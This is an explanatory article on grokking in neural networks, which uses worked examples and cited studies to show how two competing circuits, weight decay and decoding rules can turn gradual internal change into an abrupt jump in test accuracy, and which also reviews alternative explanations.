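# Why gradual circuit growth can still produce an abrupt behavioural flip

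## Grokking, circuits and logits

Grokking is a pattern in neural network training in which accuracy on unseen examples stays near chance for thousands of training steps and then climbs to 100%, although accuracy on the training examples has been perfect nearly all along. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the right answers on a set of examples. Grokking is surprising because a network that already answers all of those examples correctly would seem to have little left to learn from them, and one that still fails on new examples after thousands of steps would seem likely to go on failing. The puzzle is what changes inside the network while both accuracies stay flat.

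Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI named and first described grokking in a workshop paper, *Grokking* (2021), and then in a fuller paper with the same title (2022). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in the blanks in tables of mathematical operations. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, where *x* divided by *y* is the whole number below 97 that, when multiplied by *y*, gives *x* or exceeds it by a multiple of 97. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is 97 more than 1. Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half of the table barely improved before step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. This climb took several hundred thousand steps and looks steep partly because the time axis is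 logarithmic, so the paper's word "suddenly" needs some care.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. Power and colleagues typically saw it when the training set was close to the minimum the network needed to generalise. With larger sets, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the table in the training set, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%.

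*Omnigrok* (2022) later reported grokking, in a weaker form, on images of handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that it can occur even in ridge regression, which fits a linear formula while penalising large coefficients. They regard it as a consequence of particular training conditions, which suitable settings can remove. Grokking as a whole still has no agreed explanation, as *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) acknowledges. Competition between mechanisms inside the network is one of several proposed explanations.

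### Modular addition

Much of what we know in detail about the inside of a grokking network comes from modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock, in which sums wrap around to zero at a fixed number called the modulus. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the modulus 113. The input is a pair of whole numbers *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 112, and the right answer is the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by 113. For example, 50 + 80 = 130, so the answer is 17.

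There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830, and kept the rest as test data, used only to measure its performance. If (50, 80) is in the test data, the network is never given the answer, 17, during training. Random guessing would be right once in 113 attempts, or a little under 1% of the time.

The network receives each number as a separate symbol. The input doesn't show that 51 is next to 50, or that the symbols stand for quantities, so the network can learn the order of the numbers only from the training examples. The main experiment used a single-layer transformer. It soon reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but its test accuracy stayed low and rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training data, which here was a single training step because each step used all the training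 pairs.

A network that has only memorised the training data for this task stores some 3,830 separate answers. It has no basis for answering (50, 80) unless it stored that pair, so its answers on the test data are mostly wrong. A network that computes the rule has one procedure that works for every pair. Nanda and colleagues found that their trained network represented the numbers as positions on a circle and added them by rotation, much as one adds hours by turning the hand of a clock.

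A network that memorises the training pairs, one that computes the rule, and one that does some of each all have 100% training accuracy, so their answers can differ only on the test pairs.

### From logits to answers

For every input the network produces one raw score for each possible answer, which makes 113 scores in modular addition. These scores are the logits. If the logit of 17 is higher than the logit of 92, the network favours 17 over 92. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

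$$p(y) = \frac{e^{o_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{o_{y'}}}$$

Here $o_y$ is the logit of answer $y$, and the sum in the denominator runs over all possible answers. Suppose that for the pair (50, 80) the logit of 17 is 5 and the other 112 logits are all 0. Since $e^5$ is about 148, the answer 17 has a probability of 148/(148 + 112), or 57%. If its logit rises to 10, the probability rises to 99.5%. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 3 to all 113 of them would not change any probability.

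Training uses a single number to measure how far the network is from the right answers. For tasks of this kind, that number is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer, averaged over the training examples. In the example just given, the loss is 0.56 when the logit of 17 is 5, and 0.005 when it is 10. Accuracy is the same in both cases because 17 is already the top answer when its logit is 5.

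This difference between loss and accuracy helps explain how gradual change can produce an abrupt flip. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that once a network has every training answer right, it can still lower its loss by making its logits larger. Its parameters therefore keep changing while its training accuracy stays the same. Loss and accuracy can diverge more strikingly on unseen data. In the modular-division run of Power and colleagues, the loss on unseen examples rose between about step 100 and step 100,000 as the network put less and less probability on the right answers, yet accuracy on those examples hardly changed.

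A decoding rule turns a model's probabilities into an answer. Greedy decoding, which *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes as the simplest strategy, always picks the most probable option, which is also the one with the highest logit. Sampling picks an option at random according to the probabilities. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a language model continuing "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. Greedy decoding always picks "all", whereas sampling picks "the" about a third of the time. Accuracy in a task like modular addition follows the greedy rule, so an input counts as correct if the right answer has the highest logit, however small the margin.

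Temperature is a number $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax, and raising it makes sampling more random. In the earlier example, where the logit of 17 is 5 and all the others are 0, sampling returns 17 in 57% of attempts at $T = 1$, about 10% at $T = 2$, and 99.5% at $T = 0.5$. At each of these temperatures 17 is still the most likely answer, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number preserves their order. Temperature therefore does not affect greedy decoding, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as $T$ approaches zero, provided that no two answers tie for first place.

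### Weight decay and circuits

The cross-entropy loss pushes logits up, and larger logits usually require larger parameters. Weight decay pushes the other way. It is a steady pressure during training that shrinks the parameters, and Varma and colleagues write it as a second term in the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $\lVert\theta\rVert$ for their overall size, and $\alpha$ for the strength of the pressure. Some training procedures apply the shrinkage directly to the parameters instead. With the settings of Nanda and colleagues, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, this shrinks every parameter by 0.1% at each step. A parameter that received no other updates would lose about 63% of its size in 1,000 steps.

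Weight decay matters most once the training answers are right and the loss has only a weak effect on the weights. It then favours circuits that produce large logits from small parameters. Varma and colleagues call this property efficiency, and it is central to their explanation of grokking.

It is not entirely clear whether grokking requires weight decay. The modular-addition networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data in an arbitrary way. But Power and colleagues deliberately left weight decay out of their modular-division run, to show how late generalisation can begin. In their other experiments, weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other interventions. Some other feature of training may have played the same part in the run without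 it. One candidate is random noise during training, which Power and colleagues found also helped generalisation.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, defines a circuit broadly, as a part of the network's computation whose components jointly contribute to some behaviour. Varma and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for an internal mechanism that maps inputs to logits, and this is the useful sense for grokking. A memorising circuit would raise the logits of the stored answers on the training pairs, while a generalising circuit, which computes the rule, would raise the logit of the right answer on every pair.

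When two circuits act on the same input, their contributions to each logit add up. If one circuit contributes 3 to the logit for the output 17 and another contributes 1, the logit is 4. This is because each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which a fixed matrix converts into logits at the end. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and then summing, so each component's output contributes separately to the logits. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed that an entire one-layer transformer containing only attention, the operation that moves information between positions in the input, can be written as a sum with one term for each path from input to logits.

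Many transformers rescale the running total before reading from it, so the size of one component's share can depend on what the others have added. In deeper networks, later components also take the combined output of earlier ones as their input, so the terms still add up but are no longer independent. The modular-addition network largely avoids both problems because it has one layer and no such rescaling. Nanda and colleagues found that its logits are very nearly a weighted sum of the activities of its 512 neurons.

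Additivity guarantees only that the logits can be split into shares. It takes separate evidence to show that training produces one circuit that memorises and another that computes the rule, and that the shares come from these two circuits. Varma and colleagues model the network as two lookup tables with adjustable strengths, but they describe this model as a check on their reasoning, not a quantitative description of real networks.

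A circuit can grow steadily over a long stretch of training and still produce an abrupt change in behaviour. The network's answer depends on which circuit contributes more to the logits, so it can stay the same until the growing circuit overtakes its competitor. Behavioural evaluations judge a model only by its outputs, so they can miss the growth while it is under way.

These claims rest on different kinds of support. If a network has two circuits whose contributions add, it follows arithmetically that the larger contribution decides the top answer. The steady growth of circuits is an empirical finding. It rests largely on progress measures, which track a mechanism inside a network before the behaviour it supports appears. Researchers have developed these measures most fully in small networks on tasks such as modular addition. What evaluations can miss also depends on their design, for instance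 on whether they record only the top answer or the probabilities as well. The evidence for large language models is more indirect. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have seen grokking almost exclusively on narrow, self-contained tasks, and that current studies have not shown that its quantitative results carry over to large-scale training on text.

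## How two competing circuits turn steady growth into a flip

Varma and colleagues checked their reasoning with a pair of lookup tables, which are enough to produce an abrupt flip. Each table stands for one circuit. The generalising table has a 1 for the right answer to every input and a 0 for every other answer. The memorising table has the same entries for the training inputs, but for each unseen input it has a 1 for a wrong answer. Training adjusts only two weights, $w_G$ and $w_M$. The network multiplies the generalising table by $w_G$ and the memorising table by $w_M$, then adds the results to get its logits.

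With the 113 possible answers of modular addition, the logits are:

| Answer | Training input | Unseen input |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | $w_G + w_M$ | $w_G$ |
| Wrong answer from the memorising table | none | $w_M$ |
| Every other answer | 0 | 0 |

### The crossover

On a training input, the right answer scores $w_G + w_M$ higher than each of the 112 others. Training accuracy therefore stays at 100% as long as that sum is positive, regardless of how much each circuit contributes.

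On an unseen input the two circuits back different answers, and the logit gap decides between them. The gap is the logit of the answer favoured by the growing circuit minus the logit of the answer favoured by its competitor:

$$d = w_G - w_M$$

The network gives the memorising circuit's wrong answer while $d$ is negative and the right answer once $d$ is positive. The top answer changes exactly when $w_G$ passes $w_M$, at a point called the crossover. The other 111 answers never come first, because their logits are 0 and at least one of the two weights is always positive.

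Answers on the training inputs therefore depend on the sum of $w_G$ and $w_M$, while answers on unseen inputs depend on their difference. If $w_G$ rises and $w_M$ falls by the same amount, accuracy and cross-entropy loss on the training data stay the same.

Suppose the weights always add up to 10 and training slowly shifts weight from the memorising circuit to the generalising one. The figures below are an illustration calculated by applying the softmax to the logits above, not results from Varma and colleagues.

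| $w_G$ | $w_M$ | Probability of right answer, training input | Probability of right answer, unseen input | Loss on unseen input | Top answer, unseen input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.995 | 0.002 | 6.04 | wrong |
| 4 | 6 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 2.34 | wrong |
| 5 | 5 | 0.995 | 0.36 | 1.01 | tie |
| 6 | 4 | 0.995 | 0.71 | 0.34 | right |
| 8 | 2 | 0.995 | 0.96 | 0.04 | right |

Between the first two rows, the generalising weight doubles and the probability of the right answer rises about fortyfold, but accuracy on unseen inputs stays at zero. An equal increase in the weight, from $w_G = 4$ to $w_G = 6$, takes accuracy from zero to 100%. The loss on unseen inputs falls with every row. In the first row it exceeds 4.73, the loss from giving all 113 answers the same probability, because the network assigns high probability to a wrong answer.

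### How long the flip takes

Someone who samples answers instead of always taking the top one sees a more gradual change, and its duration is easy to work out when only two answers matter. The probability of the growing circuit's answer at temperature $T$ is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

This is 10% when $d = -T\ln 9$, or about $-2.2T$, and 90% when $d = +2.2T$. The gap has to grow by about $4.4T$ to get from one to the other. If it grows by $r$ per training step, the change takes

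$$\text{about } \frac{4.4\,T}{r} \text{ steps.}$$

For example, a gap that rises by 0.001 per step takes 20,000 steps to go from −10 to 10. At $T = 1$, the probability takes about 4,400 steps to go from 10% to 90%. At $T = 0.1$, it takes about 440. Under greedy decoding, the answer changes in a single step, near step 10,000. All three cases have the same network and training and differ only in the decoding rule.

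At $T = 1$ this is hardly abrupt, since it takes up more than a fifth of the run. Sampled answers flip sharply only when the gap's total change is large compared with the temperature. If the two weights summed to 50 instead of 10, the gap would go from −50 to 50, and the same 4.4 units would be less than a twentieth of that range.

The formula also gives too short a time when other answers have a noticeable share of the probability. In the example with 113 answers, the 111 answers with a logit of 0 have a combined probability of 27% at the crossover. The right answer goes from 10% to 90% as the gap rises from about −1.9 to 4.1, which is 6 units rather than 4.4. These extra answers delay the rise in probability but do not affect the crossover.

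If the gap's growth rate changes during training, $r$ is the rate around the crossover. A circuit that grows slowly for a long time and then accelerates will therefore produce a narrower flip than its average rate would suggest.

### When many inputs flip together

So far every unseen input has had the same gap, so greedy accuracy over the whole test set jumps from zero to 100% in one step. In real networks the gap is less uniform. A memorising circuit has learned nothing specific about pairs missing from the training data, so there is no reason to expect it to favour a wrong answer equally strongly on every such pair.

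We can allow for this by giving the wrong answer a logit of $m\,w_M$, where $m$ differs from input to input. The answer then flips when $w_G = m\,w_M$. With the weights still adding up to 10, an input with $m = 0.5$ flips when $w_G$ reaches 3.3, one with $m = 1$ flips at 5, and one with $m = 1.5$ flips at 6. If $w_G$ starts at zero and grows by 0.0005 per step, so that $w_G - w_M$ rises by 0.001 per step as before, these flips happen near steps 6,700, 10,000 and 12,000.

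Greedy accuracy at any moment is the share of inputs whose crossover has already happened, so its curve shows how the crossovers are distributed over time. Each answer changes in a single step, but accuracy across all inputs can rise much more gradually. If the crossover times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ steps, accuracy takes about $2.6\sigma$ steps to climb from 10% to 90%. That is about 500 steps when $\sigma$ is 200, and about 10,000 steps when $\sigma$ is 4,000.

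Sampling also makes the transition more gradual. With $\sigma = 200$ and the gap growing at 0.001 per step, accuracy at $T = 1$ still takes about 4,400 steps to rise from 10% to 90%, because each input takes that long by itself. With $\sigma = 4,000$, the rise takes more than 10,000 steps under either decoding rule, so the choice of rule hardly matters.

An abrupt change in overall accuracy therefore needs crossovers that fall close together. Modular addition favours this, because the generalising circuit strengthens the right answer on every pair as it grows. Varma and colleagues' explanation also needs two clusters of circuits with nothing in between, one learned quickly that generalises badly and one learned slowly that generalises well. They expect realistic tasks to be different, because a language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and these are likely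 to vary widely in how fast they develop and how efficient they are.

Measurements on language models fit this expectation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the loss on individual tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model predicts, while they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The loss on a typical token stayed on a plateau, dropped within a limited stretch of training and then settled on a lower plateau. The drops had much the same shape whether they came early or late. Their timing varied enormously, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later on, and the average loss over all tokens fell along a smooth curve. Wang and colleagues express the rate at which the average loss falls at training step $a$ as

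$$L'(a) \approx \int p(\tau)\, g(a - \tau)\, d\tau$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the distribution of learning times and $g$ is the shape of a typical drop. The curve for sampled accuracy over many inputs has the same structure, with crossover times in place of learning times. The parallel stops there, though. Wang and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to the losses as a simple description, and a sharp drop in the loss on a token does not show that two circuits were competing over it.

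Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, found a similar spread in OLMoE, an openly available language model with 7 billion parameters. They compared ten checkpoints, or copies of the model saved at different points in training. They recorded which training samples each checkpoint had already fitted, and how well it did on benchmark questions after light further training to follow instructions. They then paired groups of training samples with groups of similar benchmark questions. In each of the four mathematics pairs they show, benchmark accuracy rose some time after the training loss had levelled off. The timing differed between pairs, and Li and colleagues conclude that there is no single moment when the whole model groks.

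The results from Li and colleagues are better evidence for the spread than for the sharpness. The study sorted the benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model consistently answered them correctly. Questions grouped this way will tend to show a steep rise near that checkpoint whatever the mechanism.

### Why the balance shifts

If both circuits already give the right answer to every training input, the generalising circuit does no better than the memorising one on any training example. The growth of $w_G$ at the expense of $w_M$ must therefore come from what training does once the answers are right. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which tracks the same task through grokking, identifies two driving forces: loss reduction, which dominates the early memorising phase and makes the parameters grow rapidly, and weight decay.

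The loss still drives some change in the network after training accuracy reaches 100%. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) measures this in a modular-arithmetic run. Training accuracy reached 100% early, but the training loss fell about tenfold further, from roughly 0.002 to 0.0002, by the time accuracy on unseen data approached 99%. The loss oscillated as it fell, so the decline is clearest in the overall trend. In the lookup-table model, a tenfold fall at these low values means that the right answer's lead has grown by about 2.3 logits. According to the paper, noise in real-world data, such as wrong labels, can prevent the loss from falling indefinitely. This late improvement may then be much harder to see.

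Both circuits can supply the larger logits, but weight decay favours the more efficient one. Varma and colleagues measure efficiency by $P$, the size of a circuit's parameters when its weight is 1, so a lower $P$ means higher efficiency. They prefer this to the ratio of logit to parameter size because that ratio can change when a circuit is scaled.

They also need a rule for how parameter size grows with the weight. In a simple network with $\kappa$ layers, multiplying every parameter by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^\kappa$. By analogy, they take the parameter size of a circuit with weight $w$ to be $w^{1/\kappa}P$. The weight-decay penalty for the two circuits together is then

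$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(P_G^2\, w_G^{2/\kappa} + P_M^2\, w_M^{2/\kappa}\right)$$

We can use the values from their main simulation, $P_G = 1$, $P_M = 2$ and $\kappa = 1.2$, to compare ways of producing the same logit with weights that add up to 9. If the memorising circuit supplies all 9, the expression in brackets is about 156. If the circuits share the weight equally, it is 61. If the generalising circuit supplies 8 and the memorising circuit supplies 1, it is 36. The training loss is the same in all three cases because the sum is the same, but the last split needs less than half the overall parameter size of the first. Gradient descent moves the parameters a small step at a time in whichever direction lowers the total, so it can shift weight to the more efficient circuit even if no training answer improves.

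It is worth following this step by step, because the generalising circuit starts out with a weight close to zero:

1. The memorising weight grows until a further increase would add as much to the penalty as it would take off the cross-entropy loss. At that point the memorising weight stops growing.
2. A small increase in $w_G$ would reduce the cross-entropy loss by just as much as the same increase in $w_M$, because the training logit is their sum. It would add much less to the penalty, which rises very slowly when a weight is near zero. So $w_G$ grows.
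3. The larger sum leaves less to gain from still larger logits. The penalty on the memorising weight now outweighs the benefit, and $w_M$ shrinks.

The process ends when a small increase in either weight would raise the penalty by the same amount. With the values above, this happens when $w_G$ is 8 times $w_M$. Varma and colleagues prove a general version of this result for circuits that produce identical logits on the training data. If $\kappa$ is below 2, the best weight for each circuit is proportional to $P^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$, so the less efficient circuit keeps some weight. If $\kappa$ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit gets all the weight.

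In this example, mixing the two circuits is slightly better than using the generalising circuit alone. The expression in brackets is 36 when the 9 units are split eight to one, compared with 39 when all 9 are on the generalising circuit. The memorising circuit can keep a small weight after the crossover without affecting the top answer.

This argument assumes that the generalising circuit is more efficient. Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data, and Varma and colleagues later tested this in trained networks. The argument also assumes weight decay or something with a similar effect. With cross-entropy loss alone, nothing in the model favours one source of logits over the other.

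### The simulation

Varma and colleagues ran the lookup-table model with gradient descent to see whether these ingredients would reproduce the learning curves of grokking. To control how fast each circuit develops, they made each weight the product of two factors and let training adjust the factors:

$$w_G = w_{G_1} w_{G_2}, \qquad w_M = w_{M_1} w_{M_2}$$

The first factor of each circuit started at 0, so all the logits did too. Training changes each factor in proportion to the size of the other, so a circuit whose second factor starts very small develops slowly. The simulation had 113 possible answers, a learning rate of 0.01, $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\kappa = 1.2$. Three variants differed in the efficiency or starting speed of the circuits.

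| Variant | $P_G$ | $P_M$ | Starting value of $w_{G_2}$ | Starting value of $w_{M_2}$ | Loss on unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalising circuit slower but more efficient | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | 1 | High at first, then falls |
| Generalising circuit slower and less efficient | 4 | 2 | 0.005 | 1 | Stays high |
| Generalising circuit equally fast and more efficient | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Falls at once |

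Grokking occurred only when the generalising circuit was slower but more efficient than the memorising one. The memorising weight rose first and brought the training loss down. The generalising weight did not grow noticeably until about step 2,500. It then took over from the memorising weight, and the total parameter size fell. Varma and colleagues plotted losses, not accuracies, but all unseen inputs have the same gap in this model, so greedy accuracy on them must jump from zero to 100% at the crossover.

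When the generalising circuit was less efficient, its weight never grew, and the unseen inputs kept their memorised answers. A longer run would not have changed this, because by the theorem the best division for these settings gives the generalising circuit only an eighth of the memorising circuit's weight, so the gap would remain negative.

The equal-speed variant removed the delay. The two weights started equal, and the generalising circuit was at least as strong as the memorising one throughout. The gap was never negative, so there was no wrong answer to reverse, and the losses on training and unseen inputs fell almost together. A late flip therefore requires both a difference in efficiency and a head start for the less efficient circuit.

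Real networks show something similar. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on modular division and compared two times for each size. The generalising time was the number of epochs a network took to reach 99% accuracy on unseen pairs. The memorising time was the number of epochs a network of the same size took to fit an equivalent amount of random labels, which follow no rule. Small networks generalised faster than they could memorise, and they showed no delay between training and test accuracy. As network size increased, the memorising time fell more steeply than the generalising time, and a delay appeared roughly where the two times crossed.

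Networks with enough estimated capacity to memorise the whole training set still generalised without delay when generalising was faster than memorising. This supports the idea that the order in which the mechanisms develop matters, and that capacity to memorise is not enough for grokking. Song and Ye also fitted their formulas to moduli up to 139 and extrapolated that no network size would grok consistently above about 168. This prediction held up qualitatively at 197 and 199, where no size they tested showed a delay in every one of its ten runs.

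The match is only approximate, because the times crossed at a size that differed systematically from the size at which consistent grokking began. Song and Ye also point out that some memorising may happen while they measure the generalising time, so the two times do not cleanly separate the two processes.

### Late growth and steady growth

In the worked example, the generalising weight grew at a constant rate, and the flip came entirely from the crossover. In the simulation, the weight is the product of two growing factors, and it starts growing quickly only late.

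In the run that grokked, the loss depends only on the sum of the two circuits' weights, so it acts equally on both circuits until weight decay begins to matter. Until then, the two pairs of factors follow the same path, except that the generalising circuit's factors are 0.005 times the memorising circuit's. Each weight is the product of two factors, so the memorising circuit's head start leaves $w_G$ at $0.005^2$, or 1/40,000, of $w_M$. When $w_M$ reaches 8, $w_G$ is only 0.0002.

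From there the generalising weight has to double about 14 times to reach 4. While it is small, it grows roughly in proportion to its own size. The first ten doublings bring it only to about 0.2, so they are almost invisible on an ordinary graph, and nearly all the visible growth happens in the last four. Much of the delay and suddenness in the simulation therefore comes from how the circuit itself grows, and the crossover sharpens a change that would have been fairly quick anyway.

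Small starting values have the same effect in a related model. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) models a task made up of many separate skills, some of which come up far more often in training than others. The strength of each skill follows an S-shaped curve, staying low before it rises and then levels off. If the strengths start small enough, the model finishes learning one skill before it begins the next. Here a skill can appear suddenly without any competing circuit, because its own strength grew suddenly.

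Before a sudden rise in accuracy, the generalising circuit may therefore have grown steadily for a long time until it overtook its competitor, or it may have stayed close to zero until shortly before the rise. Accuracy is flat during the wait in both cases, but measuring the circuit directly early in training could distinguish them. In the worked example, $w_G$ is already 2 when the probability of the right answer is 0.002, while in the simulation $w_G$ can stay below 0.2 for most of the wait.

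## Other mathematical explanations of sudden change

A late jump in accuracy is not enough to show that two circuits competed. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) points out that the delay between fitting the training data and generalising can have different causes even when the learning curves look similar. Other possible causes of the jump are the way researchers score answers, a single circuit that grows suddenly, and a change in how the whole network learns. Some of these are compatible with competition, and more than one may apply to the same run.

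### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole number right with probability $p^{10}$:

| Accuracy per digit | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the whole number | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

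Raising per-digit accuracy from 50% to 70% barely changes whole-number accuracy (second row), but raising it from 80% to 99% increases whole-number accuracy from 11% to 90%.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), used this argument to question claims about emergent abilities, which small language models lack and larger ones have. They assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly as models get larger, and showed that exact-match scoring then produces curves much like the published ones. Small test sets make the change look even more abrupt. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time gets about one ten-digit number in a thousand right, so it will score zero on a test of 100 questions about nine times in ten.

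They tested the argument on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size, but when they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. With larger test sets, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Over 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench appeared under either exact-match scoring or a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability.

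The multiple-choice grade works like greedy accuracy in modular addition, so part of the argument also applies to the crossover. The tenth power doesn't arise in modular addition, because the answer is a single token. The scoring rule alone also can't explain the long delay in grokking between the rise in training accuracy and the rise in test accuracy, since both are scored the same way.

Some jumps remain when a different score is used. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models through training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. It measured accuracy, the probability of the right option, and the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer. All three improved noticeably only after pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*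 (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and some translation tasks among those that still show jumps under continuous scores. Jason Wei, who compiled a list of emergent abilities, objects on different grounds, arguing that in arithmetic only the right answer matters, as Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports.

Steady change in the logits can still produce a jump in probability, as in the earlier worked example, but this doesn't easily explain the exam results. A model that gives four options equal probability starts at 25%, and raising the logit of the right option by just 1 would lift that to 48%, so steady progress from there would have been visible early.

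### Late generalisation in linear models

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) reports grokking in a model too simple to contain two competing circuits. A linear "student" formula learns to copy a linear "teacher" formula from random inputs. An answer counts as correct if its squared error is below a threshold.

Training shrinks the error fastest in the directions that the training inputs cover well, so the training loss falls ahead of the loss on unseen inputs. Late in training, both losses shrink at the same exponential rate, with the unseen loss larger by a constant factor of $(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^{-2}$. Here $\lambda$ is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples, and it is below 1. The unseen loss therefore reaches any strict threshold later, by about

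$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-\sqrt{\lambda}}}{2\eta\,(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2}$$

steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At $\eta = 0.01$, the formula gives a delay of about 41 steps when $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 56,000 when $\lambda = 0.9$.

Nothing special happens inside the model when accuracy rises. Levi and colleagues call grokking in this setting "an artifact of the definition of accuracy". But their analysis explains the delay better than the abruptness, because their formula for accuracy implies that, with a single output, the loss on unseen data must fall about 170-fold for accuracy to rise from 10% to 90%.

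In the simplest version of the model, the loss on unseen inputs always falls, at a rate proportional to the training loss. In the modular-division run of Power and colleagues, it rose for most of the first 100,000 steps. The comparison is loose because that run used cross-entropy and the linear model uses squared error. Still, a rising loss is more consistent with growing confidence in wrong answers than with delayed progress on unseen inputs.

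Xu and colleagues prove that in ridge regression the delay before generalisation appears in the loss itself, so their explanation doesn't depend on an accuracy threshold. Their model has many more adjustable coefficients than training examples, so the data determine only some combinations of the coefficients. Gradient descent sets those combinations quickly. The others keep their random starting values until weight decay removes them, and halving a small weight decay roughly doubles the wait. In the simplest case they prove, the right output is always zero, so no generalising circuit grows and the model generalises once the random starting values have faded.

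*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* describes an intermediate case, in which a useful feature may already have nearly the right strength while leftover contributions from irrelevant features still lower test accuracy. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) found that adding irrelevant dimensions to the inputs could lengthen the delay before generalisation, and also observed grokking in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that uses no neural network. These results are compatible with late generalisation in which the irrelevant contributions weaken and the useful ones hardly change.

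### Circuits that need all their parts

A circuit can also appear suddenly because each of its parts is useful only when the others exist. The simulation with lookup tables had a mild version of this effect, since each circuit's weight was the product of two factors. The effect becomes much stronger with more parts.

Suppose the strength of a circuit is the product of $k$ parts, each of size $a$, and training reduces the squared difference between that strength and a target of 1. With gradient descent in very small steps, each part grows at the rate

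$$\frac{da}{dt} = a^{k-1}\,(1-a^k)$$

The factor $a^{k-1}$ is the product of the other parts. While they are small, changing this part hardly affects the output, so gradient descent hardly changes it. With a single part, that factor is 1 and growth is fastest at the start. Solving the equation from a starting size of $a = 0.01$ gives these times, in arbitrary units:

| Number of parts | Time to half strength | Time from 10% to 90% strength |
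|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 99 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 1.8 |

Adding parts makes the wait before the climb far longer but barely changes how long the climb takes. Four parts is a realistic number because each attention head in a transformer uses four matrices. The calculation simplifies real heads by assuming that all the parts start equal and already point in the right direction.

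This mechanism does not require a competing circuit. If only the multi-part circuit can fit the training data, training and test accuracy will jump together. The delay between these jumps in grokking requires something else as well, such as a memorising circuit that fits the training data first.

The circuit's growth may also be hard to detect in advance. A two-part circuit grows exponentially from the start, so its early progress appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A four-part circuit's early curve is nearly flat even on that scale. Halfway through its delay of 5,000 time units, its strength has only risen from 0.00000001 to 0.00000004 of the target.

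### From fixed features to learned ones

Another explanation concerns the network's features, the quantities it computes internally from the input. In the lazy regime, the features stay close to their random starting form, and training mainly changes how the network combines them. In the rich regime, training changes the features themselves.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that a grokking network first fits the training data with its initial features and only later learns features that generalise. They expect grokking when the initial features suit the task poorly and the network starts out lazy, meaning that its features barely change. The training set must also be large enough to make generalisation possible, but not so large that test loss follows training loss throughout.

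One way to test the idea is to start the network in the rich regime, for example by shrinking its initial weights or scaling down its output. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified linear models of training, reports that Kumar and colleagues removed the delay this way in various settings. The two-circuit model would predict this only if the rescaling also took away the memorising circuit's head start.

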